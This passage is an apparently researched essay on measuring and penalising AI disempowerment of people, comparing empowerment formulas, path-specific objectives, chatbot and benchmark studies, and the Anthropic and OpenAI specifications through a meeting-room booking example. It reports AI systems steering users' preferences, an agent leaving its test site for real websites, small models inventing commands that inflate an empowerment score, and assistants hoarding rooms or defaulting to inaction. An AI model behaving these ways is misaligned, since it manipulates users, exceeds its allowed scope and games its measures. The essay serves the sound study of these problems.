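Suppose the person initially wants each room on a quarter of mornings. Two explanations fit the 97%, and a log of visits would look the same under both. In the first, the advice changes what the person wants, and they would still go to the third room on any morning they wanted it. Their chance of reaching each room when they want it is then 1, and their power is 2 bits. In the second, they keep wanting different rooms but give in to the advice. They want each of the other rooms on 25% of mornings but visit it on only 1%, so their chance of reaching it when they want it is 4%. With a reliability weight of 2, the squared chances add up to about 1.005, and their power is 0.01 bits.

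Heitzig and Potham's framework can accommodate the second explanation because its model of human behaviour includes how people adapt to what the robot has already done. The model in their earlier paper also lets a person's cognitive limits vary with the situation, so designers could model advice that wears someone down. But the measure ignores changes in people's goals because it gives no extra weight to the goal a person actually has. An AI could therefore persuade a whole town to want the same thing without lowering anybody's power.

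### Good advice also narrows what people do

Suppose a newcomer wants a book on 97% of mornings and something from each of the other three rooms on 1%. They don't know which room is which, so they pick at random. Their effective empowerment is 2 bits, and they find what they want a quarter of the time. Then the robot tells them where everything is. They now go to the library on 97% of mornings and always find what they want, but their effective empowerment falls to 0.24 bits, as in case D. A robot penalized for lowering effective empowerment would therefore score better if it didn't tell them.

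Goal-attainment power gives a more sensible result here. Each chance rises from 25% to 100%, so power rises from −2 bits to 2 bits. This suggests that we can tell information from steering by asking whether the outcome still depends on what the person wants. With a plan of the building, someone who wants to read can go to the library and someone who wants the kitchen can go there. An adviser who sends them both to the first room is more like the shop assistant in Turner's example, whose customer leaves with blue shoes whatever they wanted. Truthful advice can still fail this test, for example if a robot mentions every draught in the third room but never the noise in the first.

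*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) counts an interaction with an AI as disempowering to the extent that it moves a person towards inaccurate beliefs, value judgements that aren't authentically their own, or actions that don't fit their values. Neither a change in behaviour nor deference to someone counts by itself. Losing a skill counts only if the person needed it to see the world accurately or to act on their values, so someone with GPS isn't disempowered by forgetting how to navigate by the stars. This definition is closer to ordinary judgement than any of the entropy formulas, but applying it requires knowing the person's own values.

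It can also be hard to apply. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) reports an experiment that gave randomly selected patients access to a health chatbot. Those patients said they were less likely to follow medical advice, and they were less satisfied overall. Their doctors also noticed less compliance, but found them easier to talk to and better at describing their symptoms. The paper calls the fall in compliance ambiguous. A measure based on behaviour would treat a patient who turned down an unnecessary drug the same as one who turned down a drug they needed, because both stopped complying.

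### Lights tuned to the route you will take

Advice changes what people do without removing any of their options, but an AI can also remove options without changing what people do. In an online discussion of freedom as a goal for AI, a commenter imagined a superintelligent traffic controller that knows which route a self-driving car will pick. It adjusts the lights so that this route is smoother and safer, while any other route would be slower. In a second version, some lights would never turn green if the car deviated, leaving it stuck permanently, but nobody sees this because the car never deviates.

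The commenter thought the second version was definitely a loss of freedom but probably not worth worrying about, because it has no effects. The post's writer had worse things in mind, such as a controller that bulldozes car-free neighbourhoods to improve traffic flow by 5%. The commenter replied that this is bad mainly because people like neighbourhoods more than rubble. He suggested isolating freedom by looking for cases where the available options change but the best one stays the same.

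A traffic-light controller can influence a driver without making any destination unreachable. Suppose a driver could want to reach any of four places, each ten minutes away, but always goes to one of them, the office. The controller cuts the trip to the office to eight minutes and lengthens the others to fifteen. Effective empowerment is zero before and after, because the driver never goes anywhere else, and the only trips anyone can observe have become faster. But if each minute of travel reduces the value of reaching a goal by 1%, the driver's goal-attainment power falls from 1.71 bits to 1.62. If the other three trips became impossible instead, it would fall to −0.23 bits.

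The commenter's relaxed attitude would be reasonable if the controller's predictions were always right, but they sometimes fail. They are likely to fail on unusual days, such as when the driver's child is ill and the driver needs to get to the clinic. The lights also affect what the driver learns. A driver who tries another route once and finds it slow has a reason not to try it again, which makes the controller's prediction more accurate.

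### When effort stops mattering

Eliezer Yudkowsky's worry about living among far more capable agents also concerns things that never happen. Human helpers can't foresee or arrange every part of your life, so they always leave you something to settle yourself. Even so, some parents help their children so much that the children never become strong. A superintelligent helper might arrange everything and leave you nothing to settle.

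In Yudkowsky's example, an AI has the goal that you make at least $1,000,000. It predicts that you will earn $999,750 by yourself, so it gives you $250. If you had done nothing, it would have given you the whole million, so the result never depended on you, even though you seem to have earned 99.975% of the money. Yudkowsky compares this with an AI that gives you $1,000,000 whatever you do, so that every dollar of the $999,750 you earn adds to your total. He concludes that the second AI helps you far more and constrains you less.

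The information measures give the same result. Suppose four levels of effort would earn you $0, $250,000, $500,000 or $750,000. If the AI tops up your earnings to $1 million, all four lead to the same total and empowerment is 0. If it gives you $1 million regardless of what you earn, the four totals still differ and empowerment is still 2 bits. The calculation has to include what the AI would have done if you had worked less, because if you earned $750,000, a record of what happened contains only a payment of $250,000.

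One objection, which Yudkowsky raises himself, is that his view makes the value of a gift depend on how the giver reasoned. A commenter proposed a simpler version, in which the value depends on what the AI would have done if the person had worked more or less. Designers could check this, at least in a simulation, by varying the person's effort and seeing how the AI responds.

People may also come to depend on an AI and stop trying if they believe that it will always help. The AI could try to avoid this by pretending that it won't help and then stepping in when things go badly, but Yudkowsky points out that people can want to steer their own lives, not just believe that they do.

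### A truthful assistant that wears choices down

*Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew, 2023) argues that an AI can reduce people's control over their lives even if it does exactly what they intend, because it also affects what they intend. The paper tests this in three small simulations of a person who repeatedly chooses among four options.

In the first, the options pay 1, 4, 10 or 100 points, with chances of success of 100%, 25%, 10% and 1%, so each pays 1 point on average. The person chooses at random, and an AI watches 10,000 choices, updating its estimate of each option's value as it goes. An unbiased observer would rank each option first a quarter of the time. Averaged over ten runs, the AI ranked the third option first 31% of the time and the fourth only 18%. Estimates of risky options vary more, so a lucky streak can put one first for a while.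 The AI couldn't influence the person at this stage, but it already favoured some options over others, although the person had no preference among them.

The second simulation had no AI. The value the person placed on each option drifted at random, as it might through ordinary contact with the world. The person kept choosing all four options about equally often.

The third simulation added a truthful AI that knew how much the person valued each option at the start. It recommended whichever option seemed best, and each recommendation slightly raised that option's value to the person. This effect was only 1/200 the size of the random influences, yet over 10,000 steps the person came to choose a single option almost exclusively. Their total reward was well above what it was without the AI, so the AI would have looked successful if judged by reward.

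Even very small nudges can matter if they always favour the same option, because random influences mostly cancel out. If 10,000 random influences have a typical size of 1, they leave a typical drift of about 100, while 10,000 nudges of 1/200 towards the same option add up to 50. Each nudge also makes the AI more likely to recommend that option again. When Mitelut and colleagues had the AI use only the person's starting values, the narrowing was weaker but still happened.

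Their remedy is to score the person's future goals separately from the AI's task:

K = Σ uᵢ f(gᵢ)

Here f(gᵢ) is how much goal i will contribute to the person's long-term well-being, taking into account how achievable it is. uᵢ is 1 if the AI's action hasn't lowered f(gᵢ), and a penalty factor if it has. If four goals are worth 1 each, and advice raises the first to 3 but lowers the others to 0.5 each, a plain sum rises from 4 to 4.5. With a penalty factor of 0.5, K falls to 3.75, so the advice counts as a loss.

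A goal whose value falls to zero adds zero to the formula's sum, whatever its penalty factor. If a designer chose a negative factor to make losses unacceptable, destroying a goal would therefore score better than damaging it. Defining the function f also requires a theory of well-being.

Mitelut and colleagues simulated a hard limit on how far the AI could change the value of any option, rather than this formula. With the limit in place, the person kept choosing among all four options. They call this result trivial, which is fair, because the limit directly forbids the process that caused the narrowing. The simulation shows that small, consistent nudges can overwhelm much larger random ones, but not how often this happens to real people, who get bored, have friends with other tastes and may come to distrust an adviser.

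### Ignoring gains that run through preferences

A different approach is to stop the AI from profiting when it changes what people want. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate. A person's political beliefs are one example. They train the AI on a score that leaves out any benefit it gets by changing the delicate part:

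Score of action a = U(a, Z₀)

U is the ordinary reward, and Z₀ is how the delicate part would have developed under some default action. The AI still gets credit for every other effect of its action.

In the corridor example, suppose the robot puts fresh linen only in the first room and scores a point whenever the person goes there. It can raise its average score from 0.25 to 0.97 by praising that room. With a path-specific objective, designers would calculate the score as though the person's preferences had not changed, so the average would stay at 0.25 however persuasive the robot was. The robot would score higher by putting linen in the other rooms.

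In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round gives a reward of 1. The short way gives 10, but a person is standing on that path, next to a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and takes the short way. When the person's position is the delicate part, the agent calculates its reward as if they were still on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing them and goes the long way. This removes its reason to push, but if the person ends up in the river by accident, the agent still takes the short way.

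Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method in a simulation of content recommendation, with ten types of user and ten types of article. The simulated users became more interested in whatever topics they were shown, and the ordinary system tended to make their tastes more predictable. The researchers tried three ways of estimating how preferences would have developed by default. All three slowed the drift by similar amounts without meaningful loss of accuracy, but none stopped it. Even completely random recommendations changed users' preferences somewhat.

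The method therefore removes the incentive to influence people, but the AI may still influence them. It makes an AI safe only if the delicate part is also what Farquhar and colleagues call "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do it much harm. They compare this to a puzzle box, which opens easily if you press the right spots but stays shut if you fumble with it or even use it as a hammer. Political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already hear arguments from many sides. But if the articles that most interest someone also radicalise them, a system whose only objective is to interest them will radicalise them without any incentive to do so. Proving that something is stable seems hard. Outside a simulation, designers also generally need extra assumptions to estimate the default when effects build up over several steps.

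They also have to decide what counts as delicate. If only preferences do, the robot can still gain reward by giving people false beliefs about the rooms, but if beliefs do too, it gets no reward for telling a newcomer where the library is.

### Disempowerment in chatbot conversations

Sharma and colleagues looked for this kind of influence in 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Anthropic's chatbot Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. One AI model filtered out conversations of little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest for three risks, each from none to severe. The risks were that Claude might distort the user's picture of reality, make moral judgements for them, or take over decisions and actions that depend on their values. Because a transcript seldom reveals a user's real values, the study mainly measured the potential for disempowerment.

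Severe cases were rare. The most common of the three kinds, potential distortion of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Sharma and colleagues point out that this would be about 76,000 conversations a day if there were 100 million in total. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those on software development.

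In some conversations, users repeatedly asked what to say to a partner or a date and appeared to send the AI's words unchanged. Some later said they regretted it, with phrases like "it wasn't me". They could have written something else at any point, so counting their options would show no loss. The study found signs that users had acted against their own values in 0.018% of conversations, and that they had adopted and acted on false beliefs in 0.048%. These are probably underestimates, because many people who regret following advice never tell the chatbot.

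In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of positive ratings than average. The share was also above average where users had adopted false beliefs, but well below average where they seemed to have acted against their values. Training an AI to earn users' approval could therefore encourage some of this behaviour.

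The study has several weaknesses. It covers one company's product, and that company employed the two lead researchers. It looks at each conversation in isolation, so it can't track whether anyone grows more dependent over time. The AI rater's severity ratings were within one level of human raters' more than 95% of the time, but one level can be the difference between moderate and severe. Problems also became more common in the rated sample between late 2024 and late 2025, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the models, the users or the users' willingness to confide had changed.

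*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested how AI models respond to situations like these. It gave 25 models 500 messages for each of six behaviours. One AI model wrote the messages and another marked the replies, deducting points for specific faults.

| Behaviour | What the simulated user sends | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | A question that lacks crucial information | 24.2% |
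| Avoid value manipulation | A decision that sets an unusual value, such as a love of palindromes, against ordinary benefits such as money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | A paragraph with one false statement in it | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | A request to make a major life decision for the user | 39.2% |
| Encourage learning | A request for guidance that doesn't give away the answer | 33.5% |
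| Maintain social boundaries | A proposal that the AI become, say, the user's partner or financial adviser | 33.0% |

When users asked for a major decision, the typical model expressed some hesitation but still recommended a course of action, much like the robot in case D. Anthropic's models supported users' agency most overall but scored lowest on value manipulation, at 25.1%. Newer models weren't reliably better. The Claude 3.5 models scored about 90% on social boundaries, while the Claude 4 models scored between 12% and 24%.

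These scores describe replies to single messages from simulated users, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. The scores also depend on debatable views about agency. For example, an experienced user may prefer a quick answer over a clarifying question. In a check with 468 people, the AI marker's scores agreed moderately well with the average human score, and more closely than individual people's scores did. Sturgeon and colleagues advise against treating the scores as a target, and the benchmark doesn't measure whether people gained or lost control over their lives.

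Studying dependence requires following the same people over time. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with AI characters, and 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship with an AI predicted lower well-being, through less interaction with other people. The study didn't assign anyone to use a companion, so lonelier people may have relied on one more. Only 37% of the original group returned, and the researchers' statistical correction for this can't rule out that the people who left were different. If companionship does cause some of the decline, a penalty on removing options would not prevent it, because these users could still have chosen to spend the time with other people.

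## Writing the objective down and testing it

Anyone drafting an objective of this kind must decide whose constraint counts, what to compare the AI's actions with, what period to cover, which measure to use, and how much weight to give constraint against the task. It helps to make these decisions in that order, because each depends on the ones before it. For example, a weight of 0.5 means nothing until the drafter has chosen a unit for the penalty.

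The manager's scheduling assistant that Yang and colleagues describe is simple enough to work through by hand. Say that the office has two meeting rooms and three time slots, so six bookings are possible. A client is coming to see the manager but hasn't confirmed the time or the number of guests. There is a 70% chance that the meeting will need one particular booking, and a 10% chance for each of three others. The task score is the probability that the manager gets the right room, assuming that colleagues take whatever the assistant doesn't hold. The assistant has four plans:

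- Book nothing, for a task score of 0.
- Hold the likeliest booking, for 0.7.
- Hold all four "in case", for 1.
- Put tentative holds on all four, also for 1. Colleagues can still book these, but the assistant bumps them if the manager turns out to need the room.

### Whose constraint, compared with what, and for how long

If the penalty counts only constraint on the manager, the assistant will hold all four bookings, since this takes nothing from the manager. The penalty therefore has to cover colleagues too, and the drafter must choose whether to add up their losses, average them or use only the largest. To keep the numbers small, the penalty here is the loss to one colleague who might want any of the six bookings, and the manager's gains do not reduce it.

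The obvious baseline is an empty calendar, which gives the colleague six options, or 2.58 bits. Holding one booking leaves five options (2.32 bits), and holding four leaves two (1 bit). But without the assistant, the manager might have held one booking by hand. Against that baseline, holding one booking incurs no penalty, and the penalty for holding four falls from 1.58 bits to 1.32. This baseline is more realistic, but it lets the assistant continue the manager's bad habits. If the manager always used to hold four bookings, the assistant can do the same without penalty.

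The period over which loss is measured matters even within one day. Four firm holds, made one after another, cause the colleague losses of 0.26, 0.32, 0.42 and 0.58 bits. If the drafter tells the assistant to ignore any loss below 0.6 bits, and the assistant checks each booking separately, it allows all four. The tolerance should therefore apply to the day's bookings together. Over several months, colleagues who keep finding the rooms taken may stop looking and meet in the café instead, which a calculation for a single day would miss.

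### Choosing the measure and the weight

This table gives the penalty for each plan, measured against the empty calendar. The last row gives the weight above which the assistant books nothing.

| Plan | Any causal effect | Lost certainty, as uncertainty (bits) | Lost certainty, as average chance of success | Removed options (bits) | Power, ζ = 2 (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
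| Hold one | 1 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Hold four | 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| Tentative holds on four | 1 | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.41 |
| Stops booking above a weight of | 1 | No such weight | 6 | No such weight | 2.66 |

The causal definition gives every plan the same penalty, except booking nothing, which gets none. The assistant picks either of the two plans that cover all four bookings when the penalty's weight is below 1, and books nothing when it is above 1.

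Only tentative holds raise the uncertainty H(S|A), because a colleague who can see that a room is taken knows exactly what will happen. An assistant penalized for this uncertainty would therefore hold all four bookings firmly, whatever the penalty's weight. If the penalty instead counts removed options, the assistant would use tentative holds at any weight, because they leave all six bookings open, even though a colleague who takes the booking most likely to last has only a 30% chance of keeping it.

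The colleague's average chance of success is five in six with either tentative holds or one firm hold, because the manager ends up with one of the six bookings in both cases. Goal-attainment power separates the two plans because it gives less weight to unreliable options. With tentative holds, the colleague's chances are 100% for two bookings, 90% for three and 30% for one. The squares of these six chances add up to 4.52, which gives 2.18 bits of power.

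With the power measure, the assistant uses tentative holds up to a weight of about 2.06, holds one booking between there and 2.66, and books nothing above that. If the calendar software doesn't allow tentative holds, the assistant holds four bookings below a weight of 0.17, fewer as the weight rises, and only one between 0.31 and 2.66. A weight of 1 would be reasonable in that office. But if the drafter adds up the losses of ten such colleagues, the upper limit falls from 2.66 to 0.27, and an assistant with a weight of 1 books nothing.

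None of these figures includes the trouble of moving a meeting after inviting people to it. The drafter could include it by adding a goal, such as holding the meeting at the time announced. Heitzig and Potham allow this because they define a goal as what a person would like the world to be like. They chose this simple definition partly because they expect it to make the list of goals easier to derive. They note that some critics would prefer to start from values, which would require the AI to understand the world more deeply, or from fundamental freedoms, which are hard to list.

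### Checks for a draft

A drafter can look for the failures described in earlier sections by running the assistant in a simulated office and changing one thing at a time.

| Problem | What to try | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Inaction | Raise the weight gradually from zero | The assistant goes straight from holding every useful room to booking nothing |
| Refusal to join shared activity | Let it compete with colleagues for a free room under the same rules | It never takes a room that somebody else might want |
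| Rewarded randomness | Let it reassign rooms by lottery | Its penalty falls when it does so |
| Refusal to keep rules | Ask it to enforce a limit of one booking per team | It grants every request, and the busiest team takes all the rooms |
| Control of third parties | Let it message everyone who books rooms | It presses people to keep fixed routines or stay away |
| Loss to bystanders | Calculate each colleague's power separately | The manager gains while a colleague loses |
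| Steering by advice | Have it recommend slots to people who want different ones | They all end up in the slot it recommended |

An assistant that passes in simulation may still fail in a real office. Schimpf and Fluri argue that a method for limiting side effects should come with guarantees before the AI first acts in the real world. With relative reachability, attainable utility preservation and the future-task method, the AI must first explore to learn the values it uses to calculate the penalty. If it explores in a simulation, what it learns may not carry over to the real world. If it explores in the real world, its side effects are not reliably limited until it has finished. Schimpf and Fluri did no experiments, but their reasoning also applies to an assistant that books meeting rooms. The assistant could watch the calendar for a month before booking anything, but it would not learn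 how colleagues react once an assistant is taking the rooms.

Heitzig and Potham ask for independent attempts to break their approach, and for trials with real people in large settings where safety matters. They also expect their robot to shift power between people, or from one time to another, when this raises the total, and are unsure whether that is a fault. A drafter could check for it by comparing each colleague's position this week and next, because an assistant might leave someone no choice of rooms today and make up for it with a wide choice on Friday.

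### Estimating the penalty when nobody can list the outcomes

A colleague's whole working week is too much to write out in full, as one could with six bookings, so the AI has to estimate how much the colleague's actions affect the week.

One method is sampling, in which a program starts from the present situation, simulates many possible continuations, and counts how often each action leads to each outcome. Du and colleagues used random simulations like this in 2020 to train assistants that increase a person's empowerment, and Yang and colleagues used sampling in their grid worlds. Counting works when the same outcomes recur, but it works badly with text, where "the 10 o'clock room is taken" and "somebody has booked the room at 10" would be counted as different outcomes.

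In 2024, Myers and colleagues replaced the counts with learned representations. They trained neural networks to recognise which future belongs with which action, and used these networks to estimate effective empowerment. According to *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, these earlier experiments typically took place in simple grid worlds or video games.

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, extended the method to text. They measured how much AI agents control their surroundings, not how much people do, but the same calculation would work with a person's actions. Their system first converts each piece of text into a list of numbers, so that two descriptions of the same situation get similar lists. It then learns to pick out what really happened later from a batch of futures that belong to other records. It does this once knowing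 only the situation, and again knowing the agent's action as well. The estimate is the average difference between the two scores:

Estimated empowerment = average of [score(situation, action, future) − score(situation, future)]

With ideal training, each difference is the logarithm of how many times more probable that future becomes once you know the action. If a colleague picks one of six free bookings at random and always gets it, knowing the choice makes the outcome six times as probable, so the difference is log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits.

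Song and colleagues tested the method on two games where they could calculate the true values, a grid world and the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between rods. The estimates ranked situations in nearly the right order, with rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 (1 would be a perfect match). When they reworded the descriptions, direct counting had typical errors of 0.30 bits in the grid world and 0.44 in the puzzle, compared with 0.05 and 0.13 for the learned estimates. An error of 0.13 bits is still half of what the colleague loses when the assistant holds one room. A penalty based on such estimates could probably detect an assistant that holds four rooms, but might often be wrong about one that holds a single room.

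The researchers then applied the method to agents using simulated websites and customer-service tools. On three of the four kinds of website, agents with higher estimated empowerment tended to earn more reward, with correlations between 0.83 and 0.94. On shopping sites there was no such relationship, perhaps because success depended on reasoning about prices.

Two of the failures matter for using the estimate in an objective. On a simulated discussion forum, one model left the test site for real websites in 40% of its runs. It did badly at its tasks, but reaching many different pages raised its estimated empowerment. In a retail test where almost every attempt failed, the smaller models invented invalid commands and received a different error message for each. This raised their estimated empowerment above the larger model's, because their actions did determine which error appeared. Mutual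 information can't distinguish outcomes that somebody wants from outcomes that nobody wants, so a colleague struggling with a broken calendar could also get a high estimate.

The estimate worked better for detecting when an agent gained access to something. Song and colleagues hid a username and password on a website that the agent needed to log in to. The estimate averaged 0.27 bits for typing valid details and −0.09 bits for typing invalid ones. The true quantity can't be negative, so the second figure also shows the size of the error. A designer could use such a signal to check whether an assistant is gaining powers it doesn't need for its task.

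### Assistants trained to empower their users

Most tests of empowerment as a training objective for language models have involved one user and no bystanders. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* describes an assistant that suggests code as a programmer types. The researchers took 4,138 programming problems, each with an attempted solution written by an AI model standing in for the human. They cut each solution at a random point and had a language model estimate the probability of each token (a short piece of text) that followed. They multiplied these probabilities and trained the assistant to suggest the longest continuation whose combined probability stayed above a threshold.

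In the simulated tests, the threshold was about 80%. If the next three tokens have probabilities of 95%, 90% and 95%, the product is 81%, so the assistant learns to suggest all three. If the fourth has a probability of 60%, the product drops to 49%, and the assistant learns to stop and leave the decision to the programmer.

In tests on 554 problems, with another AI model playing the programmer, this training raised the success rate by an average of 192% over that of an assistant trained in the ordinary way to continue the text. In a later study, 18 people each spent 15 minutes with the new assistant and 15 with an untrained one limited to short suggestions. Neither the participants nor the researchers knew the order.

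| Result | Trained to empower | Comparison assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | About 208 | About 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion | 43.6 characters | 82.2 characters |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

People evidently liked an assistant that interrupted less and stopped sooner. The study didn't measure whether they gained control over the result, so it is weaker evidence of that. The training method also approximates effective empowerment only roughly, because it estimates how unpredictable the programmer's next action is without considering whether that action matters later. For example, a variable's name can be very hard to predict even though it hardly matters to the program, and a line that deletes a database can be easy to predict.

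*Care-Conditioned Neuromodulation for Autonomy-Preserving Supportive Dialogue Agents* (2026) comes closer to a task score minus a penalty. Its emotional-support chatbot generates several candidate replies and chooses among them with a formula that rewards helpfulness and support for the user's autonomy, and subtracts points for coercion and for encouraging dependency. The system scored 0.25 higher on this formula than a chatbot with ordinary fine-tuning, and 0.07 higher than versions trained on preferences between replies, while remaining about as supportive. Some gain was almost inevitable because the same formula was used to choose the replies and to measure the result, but a small human evaluation also favored the system.

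Leaving the penalty out may be risky even if users are happy with the result. Sharma and colleagues studied a preference model, which developers use in training to score replies roughly as people would. They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering replies, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one several times, and kept the answer the preference model scored highest. The preference model sometimes chose a potentially disempowering reply when a better alternative was available. Sharma and colleagues suggest making empowerment an explicit part of what such models reward. The prompts were artificial, so the experiment doesn't measure how often this happens in ordinary use.

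### Stating the aim in words

A drafter can also describe the aim in ordinary language and train a model to follow it. Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, propose training models whose only goal is to empower a designated person to guide and correct them. Their paper is a research plan and reports no results, but it includes short stories that label an AI's behaviour as right or wrong. In one, the AI finds a refrigerator door open. It closes the door, because the person can easily reopen it but can't unspoil the food, and tells the person what it did. In another, a person tells the AI to throw away all the food in the pantry, and the AI gives the usable cans to a food bank. Potham and Harms count this as wrong because the AI pursued an aim of its own.

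The stories express a concern for options that a formula might miss, including the option of having your instructions followed. But the designated person takes priority, so if that person is the manager, holding four rooms is acceptable unless the manager objects, and the colleagues have no separate protection.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published long descriptions of how their models should behave. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which Anthropic published in January 2026, says that the company's AI model Claude should respect users' right to decide matters "within their own life and purview". If a user wants a bug fixed in a way that Claude thinks is wrong, Claude can object but should then try to do it the user's way. This protects only the options people are entitled to, so it resembles the rights-based definition. It would be easier to apply to the bug fix than to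 deciding who gets the last meeting room.

Other passages concern more than the number of options people have. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to offer balanced perspectives and be wary of promoting its own views, partly because it talks to so many people that small nudges could make opinions more uniform. Counting options would miss this kind of steering. They accept reliance on Claude if the person would endorse it on reflection. For instance, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it. Applying this test requires some idea of what the person values.

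Askell and Carlsmith hold Claude to a higher standard when it acts on its own judgement than when it follows instructions, just as a financial adviser is more to blame for moving a client's money into bad investments unprompted than for doing so at the client's request. This is close to Miller's view that a constraint depends on who is responsible for it. For harm to third parties, they ask Claude to consider how likely, severe, widespread and reversible it is, and whether people consented. They also insist that an unhelpful response is never automatically safe, which rules out treating inaction as harmless by default.

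OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version) has more detailed rules for agents. The assistant and the user must share an understanding of which smaller goals the assistant may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when it must stop to ask. The assistant may not go outside these limits even if that seems to be in the user's interest. Each agreement needs a time limit, after which the assistant stops until the user confirms a new agreement. OpenAI warns against asking for confirmation too often, because users might start approving everything automatically.

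Within those limits, the assistant should minimise side effects, especially irreversible ones. OpenAI's examples include spending money, sending emails, deleting files and generating text, which takes the user's time. This is the causal definition with an exemption for whatever the user has agreed to. OpenAI also addresses certainty by telling the assistant to avoid lasting bad surprises. Preferring reversible actions, such as archiving old emails instead of deleting them, protects the user's options.

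OpenAI prefers actions that the assistant can reverse itself to those the user would have to undo. This is convenient for the user, but it has the same weakness as penalties based on the AI's own options. The colleagues can't cancel a booking assistant's four holds, even though the assistant can do so in a second. OpenAI separately asks for as little disruption as possible to people who aren't users, and this rule would protect the colleagues. But they have no part in agreeing the limits, and the rule doesn't specify how much disruption a better chance of a room for the manager would justify.

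The two companies treat inaction differently. OpenAI tells its models to default to it when two of the highest-level rules conflict. Askell and Carlsmith say that refusing never violates Claude's few absolute prohibitions, but warn that it may conflict with their other guidance. An assistant that follows either document will sometimes have to judge for itself how much a colleague's choice of rooms matters.

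OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe an August 2026 update to the rules. The named changes concern teenagers, false premises, outdated guidance and the model's own limits, not autonomy or side effects, though the notes also mention small edits. OpenAI kept the same general aim in *Our approach to the Model Spec*, where it expects agents to fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling their effects on the world.

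Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as described. OpenAI has published test prompts for checking its models against the rules, but they cover only text conversations, so outsiders can't use them to find out whether a booking assistant would leave the colleagues a room. The company measures the behaviour of agents with internal tests.
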